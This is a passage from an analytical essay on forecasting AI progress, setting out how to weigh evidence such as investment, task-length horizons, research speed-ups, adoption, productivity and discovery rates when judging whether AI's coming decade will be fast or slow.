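The panel repeated this mistake in 2026. Its median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published the 3.1-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it had doubled every four months from 3.1 hours, it would have reached eight hours in about October 2026. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute itself concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

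A forecast about mathematics may be wrong in the same direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are among the hardest in mathematics. On 21 November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded that an Anthropic mathematician had claimed a proof of one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, found while working with Claude. Mathematicians still have to check the proof and then decide how much Claude contributed. Another proof, announced the same day, involved no AI.

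These errors don't show that the panel's date for AGI is also too late. Benchmarks test the kind of work AI learns fastest, but AGI, as the panel defines it, must be able to do every office job. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median doesn't show their wide spread.

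Claims that progress was about to stall have done badly. The S-curve that put the inflection point in June 2025 failed within months. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, publicly withdrew his conclusion that AI development was in a slump, as Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. He attributed his change of mind to Claude Opus 4.5, which convinced many programmers that AI agents had become useful. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who had said in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away, was astonished by the new coding agents that December. His ten-year estimate could still be right, since better coding agents aren't AGI.

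Predictions that human-level AI is imminent have a long history of failure. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group of experts it examined has shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, but none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

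Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei describes this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for committing to a date but considers the prediction unlikely to come true.

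## Which observations would tell a fast decade from a slow one

Anthropic's prediction has a date, so it will soon be clear whether it came true. Most news about AI is less informative, because developments such as a higher test score or another large data centre are expected in all four scenarios.

### How far an observation should move the odds

An observation supports a scenario if it is likelier in that scenario than in the others. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by this ratio updates the odds:

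new odds = old odds × (probability in a fast decade / probability in a slow one)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance that at least half of US firms use AI by the end of 2029 is 60% in a fast decade and 15% in a slow one. That outcome is four times as likely in a fast decade, so if it happens, someone who started with even odds should move to 4 to 1, an 80% chance of a fast decade. The chance that fewer than half of firms use AI by then is 40% in a fast decade and 85% in a slow one, so that outcome should lower the odds to about 1 to 2, a 32% chance of a fast decade.

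A sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 9 would only get to 4 to 9, or 31%, after seeing half of firms use AI. The two people would still disagree, but both should have multiplied their odds by four. They need to agree on the probabilities in advance, because almost anyone can explain afterwards why their scenario predicted the result.

Two observations that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 move even odds to 16 to 1, but only if they are independent within each scenario. Business adoption and AI companies' revenue are not independent, since more customers usually mean more revenue.

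The ratio also depends on which scenarios one compares. If firms keep adopting AI at the present speed, half of them will use it by early 2029, whether capability keeps doubling or starts to slow that year. Reaching that level on schedule would therefore be good evidence about the speed of adoption, but almost no evidence about whether capability is still doubling.

### What both camps expect anyway

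*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint essay by three *AI 2027* authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, and their best-known critics, Narayanan and Kapoor. It grew out of a workshop that July, where Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Their forecasts for the next few years overlapped, even though the two camps disagree sharply about the long run.

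Both camps thought AI might beat the best human experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028. Neither camp would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Either result would therefore be weak evidence for one camp over the other.

They did agree that developing and deploying "strong AGI" within ten years would be decisive. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this result would mean their view has failed or is no longer useful, though their view could survive if AI reached the same point more gradually.

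The other camp didn't name a result that would refute its view as clearly. But *AI 2027* predicted that AI's failures at simple errands would be fixed within about ten years, and that strong AGI would more likely than not arrive in the same period. If AI still couldn't book a flight in 2036, that would be strong evidence against this view.

Two of the shared predictions already look doubtful. Both camps thought that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", because the remaining parts would hold it back. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace while people still run the research comes close to contradicting this. Both also expected that AI wouldn't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. In 2026, AI helped solve several open mathematical problems, although people still had to choose the problems and check the answers.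 If these predictions fail, both camps were too cautious about the near term, but that alone wouldn't settle their disagreement about the 2030s.

### Evidence that looks stronger than it is

A benchmark that models have nearly mastered barely helps distinguish the two scenarios. If a near-perfect score has probability 0.95 in a fast decade and 0.85 in a slow one, observing it shifts even odds to only about 1.1 to 1 in favor of the fast decade.

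A single impressive model is weak evidence of a new trend. When Claude Mythos Preview came out, Todd pointed out that it was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. With many releases, at least one is also likely to look like a break in the trend by luck. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of twenty does is 64%.

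User counts have the opposite problem. They change steadily, but in most scenarios they end up near the same ceiling.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). When METR later surveyed AI users, its own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about that result. Counting merged code isn't a good substitute for self-reports because, as Kwa notes, AI may simply write longer code.

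### Indicators from chips to wages

Better evidence comes from tracking every stage from investment in AI to what workers produce and earn. The next table gives two thresholds for each date, separated by a slash. Reaching the first favours fast growth, and reaching the second favours slow growth. Results between them provide little evidence either way.

| Indicator | Latest value | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
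|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending as a share of world output | almost 1% | 2% / 1% | 5% / 1% | 10% / 1% |
| Yearly gain in training speed on fixed hardware | about 2.5× | 6× / 1.5× | 6× / 1.5× | 6× / 1.5×, on a harder target |
| Length of real research task that AI finishes alone half the time | about 2 hours | a week / a day | a year / a week | too long to test / under a year |
| Pace of AI progress with growth in staff and compute held at its old rate | about 1.7 times the old pace | 3 / 1.3 | 5 / 1.5 | 5 / 1.5 |
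| Share of US working hours spent using AI | 5.3% | 10% / 7% | 30% / 9% | 60% / 12% |
| US productivity growth, three-year average | about 2% | 3% / 2% | 3.5% / 2.5% | 5% / 2.5% |
| Workers' share of national income | roughly 60% | 57% / 60% | 50% / 60% | 40% / 60% |

These thresholds are unofficial. Some extend growth rates from the scenarios and others are judgements, so they are better for showing what to look for than for deciding whether the decade is fast or slow. In the scenario where models improve fast but uptake is slow, the rows on capability and research should reach the fast thresholds and the last three rows the slow ones.

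If AI investment keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, it will pass 2% of world output in 2028 and reach about 10% in 2031. Such growth would be evidence for continued doubling or self-accelerating progress, because lenders would probably not fund it unless revenue kept up. If investment stays near 1% of world output, that favours slower growth. Investment figures are available early, but investors can collectively be wrong for years, and better software could speed up progress without more spending.

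Total compute also doesn't show what companies use it for. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the compute used for models of that class in the analysed training runs fell by 59% in a week. Runs on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so the total hardly changed.

The ideal test of capability per unit of input would fix the hardware and the target, then measure how much faster people can train a model to reach that target. A public contest called nanoGPT does this for a small language model. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or 2.5-fold a year on average. If progress were twice as fast, training time would fall about 6-fold a year (2.5 squared). Several years at that rate would be evidence for self-accelerating progress, while a drop to 1.5-fold a year would be evidence for slower growth, as in the calculations for a slowdown in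 compute.

But new records in a contest would eventually stop even if research was accelerating, because a few seconds of training can't become a thousand times shorter. Tricks that work in a small model may also fail in a large one.

AI can now complete real work tasks of about two hours, a rough estimate from OpenAI's success rates. If that length doubles every five months, as it seems to have done since March, it will pass a working week in 2028. If it doubles every 13 months, as it might once chips run short, it will reach only about a day by then. A result near a week would suggest that the five-month doubling had continued, and would count against Naam's argument that success on real work is falling further behind benchmarks.

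This test needs a random sample of the work people want done. OpenAI's September analysis left out sessions whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine, and those may include much of the vaguest work. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin lists how much worse AI does on messy work than on neat tasks as one of four main open questions about when AGI will arrive. He considers some odd attempts to measure this gap, such as simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

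Longer tasks are harder to judge. Becker, in notes from AI Engineer, warns that if horizons keep doubling, researchers won't have time to build and validate long enough tasks between evaluations. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that even people's performance on months-long work is hard to judge, so measured capabilities may increasingly diverge from the ones that matter.

The **research speed-up**, meaning how many times as fast AI makes research, is the indicator that best distinguishes self-accelerating progress from steady doubling. Only a value that keeps rising would show acceleration. If compute growth slowed sharply after 2028, AI would have to make research roughly three times as fast just to preserve today's pace. A value near 3 in 2031 would therefore fit steady doubling, and a value below 1.5 would favour slower growth. METR's present estimate is too imprecise to separate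 these outcomes.

Holding staff and compute fixed is difficult. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday its research staff did, and each researcher ran more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase in experiments doesn't show how much AI contributed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increases in spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI.

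A randomised trial could solve this by letting chance decide who may use AI. But when METR (2026) repeated its trial with software developers, the sample lacked many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and probably some of the keenest AI users. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. It thinks its result probably underestimates how much AI helps, and expects this selection problem to get worse as AI improves. A company could instead give comparable teams the same staff and chips but let only some use its newest model. That would measure the gain from one generation of models to the next, and researchers might resist it less than working without AI.

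The share of working hours spent using AI has risen by about 0.6 points a year. At that rate, it would reach roughly 8% in 2031; if it doubled every two years, it would reach 30%. A low share in 2031 would suggest slow uptake, but only if people still supervise AI while it works. An employee who starts five agents and leaves them to work alone may report a few minutes of AI use for many hours of output. If agents become independent, surveys will also have to count the agents' hours.

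**Productivity and wages.** These measure AI's effect on the whole economy, but modest changes take years to detect. Suppose yearly productivity growth typically strays from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, and the odds are even that the trend is 2% or 3%. One year of 3% growth moves the odds to only 1.25 to 1 in favor of the 3% trend. Five years that average 3% move them to 3 to 1, and ten years to 9 to 1. Growth of 18% would be obvious at once, so detection takes years only when the scenarios predict similar growth.

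A productivity boom would suggest fast uptake, but recessions, data revisions and the construction of data centres can also distort the figures. Wages help to show whether AI is making workers more productive or replacing them. If it mainly makes them more productive, pay should rise roughly in line with output. If it replaces them, a larger share of income should go to the owners of chips and software and a smaller share to workers. Average wages can mislead because they rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs and are no longer counted.

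### Whether discoveries have sped up

Records of discoveries are harder to tune for than benchmarks, because a developer can train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark but not on the answer to an unsolved problem. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. They found a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

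The clearest results concern security flaws in software. The table includes OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, and cURL, which transfers data. It gives the 2026 counts as a yearly rate.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8× | 42% |
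| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× | 1% |

Broader databases also recorded more flaws. By early August, the US national database contained as many flaws from 2026 as from all of 2025. The rise was generally smaller among severe flaws, and much smaller among those known to have been exploited. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones. Attackers can start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public, so growth in exploited flaws may still catch up.

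Part of the increase may come from more spending rather than greater ability. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in AI usage for finding and fixing flaws. AI is clearly good at this work, but we would expect the same result in most of the scenarios.

New work in mathematics is appearing faster than anyone can judge its value. On the main preprint site, new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. Cunningham and Rush also checked famous lists of open problems. AI helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems. It also helped to settle one problem and half of another on Ben Green's list of 100. Mathematicians had previously solved just under two of Green's problems a year, so the increase could easily be chance.

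A list of problems posed by Paul Erdős is much longer and shows a clearer increase, with a surge of solutions credited to AI in 2026. But its dates are unreliable, and the solution rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons nobody has explained. The lists of Hilbert's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems are too short to show a trend. Progress on another list, of 78 problems in computational geometry, has slowed since 2010.

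Algorithms matter most for self-accelerating progress, because better algorithms make AI research more productive. None of the seven series METR examined shows a clear acceleration.

| Series | What happened |
|---|---|
| nanoGPT training speed | Regular progress since September 2025, with five contributions credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10, training an image classifier | An AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, not unusual by past standards |
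| Gurobi, software for planning problems | Yearly gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB, a library of similar problems | Steady improvements, with the largest waves in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change |
| Hutter Prize for compressing text | No new record since October 2023 |
| Theoretical speed limit for multiplying matrices | Tiny improvements since 2010, all of them proved by people |

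Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, since other researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. One explanation is that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic also deliberately limits how much its public models help with building advanced AI.

The result is therefore weak evidence against self-accelerating progress. Suppose the public record had an 80% chance of showing no acceleration by mid-2026 if progress wasn't accelerating itself, and a 50% chance if it was, because secrecy could hide the acceleration. Seeing no acceleration would then lower a 50% chance of self-accelerating progress to 38%. METR's later findings at Anthropic are evidence for self-accelerating progress. Acceleration in several of the public series would be harder to dismiss, because anyone could check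 it.

### Proof that comes too late

Spending figures arrive within months but fit several scenarios. A productivity boom would rule out more of them but takes years to confirm. People can safely wait for better evidence if growth is slow, but if AI speeds up its own development, waiting leaves them less time to respond.

In the earlier example of software progress with r at 1.3, progress starts at one doubling every six months and accelerates until the formula breaks down after 29 months. At any moment, the time left is 29 months divided by how many times faster progress has become since the start.

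| Pace compared with the start | Months gone | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 7 | 22 |
| 2 times | 14 | 14 |
| 3 times | 19 | 10 |
| 10 times | 26 | 3 |

Nobody knows whether r is above 1, and a real process would meet some limit before the formula breaks down. But while such a process lasts, waiting to see twice the speed-up leaves half as much time to act. A speed-up of 1.3 is hard to distinguish from noise, and by the time it reaches 10 there may be no time left to pass a law.

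Outsiders also learn about a speed-up late. METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later. In the example, that delay would take up over a quarter of the time left after the pace had doubled. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration is clear only if you count unreleased models. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish concedes that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies.

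Governments can have good reason to act on the possibility of a fast decade even when a slow one is more likely. Suppose that doing nothing in a fast decade would do nine times as much harm as acting needlessly in a slow one. Acting then makes sense once the chance of a fast decade is above 10%. The objection is that this reasoning could let frightening but unlikely stories justify almost anything, and that each false alarm makes people less willing to listen to the next. Restrictions on research also delay whatever good it would do. Weak evidence therefore makes a better case for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse than for a long pause.

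Measures that produce the evidence sooner are among the cheapest. Both camps in the Asterisk essay want AI companies to report on their systems, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers, and want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion". In its May review, METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which would change before the research is automated. OpenAI thinks the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to report often enough. Annual reports would suffice if capability grew at a steady rate, but in the example only ten months remain once the pace has tripled, so an annual report could arrive too late.
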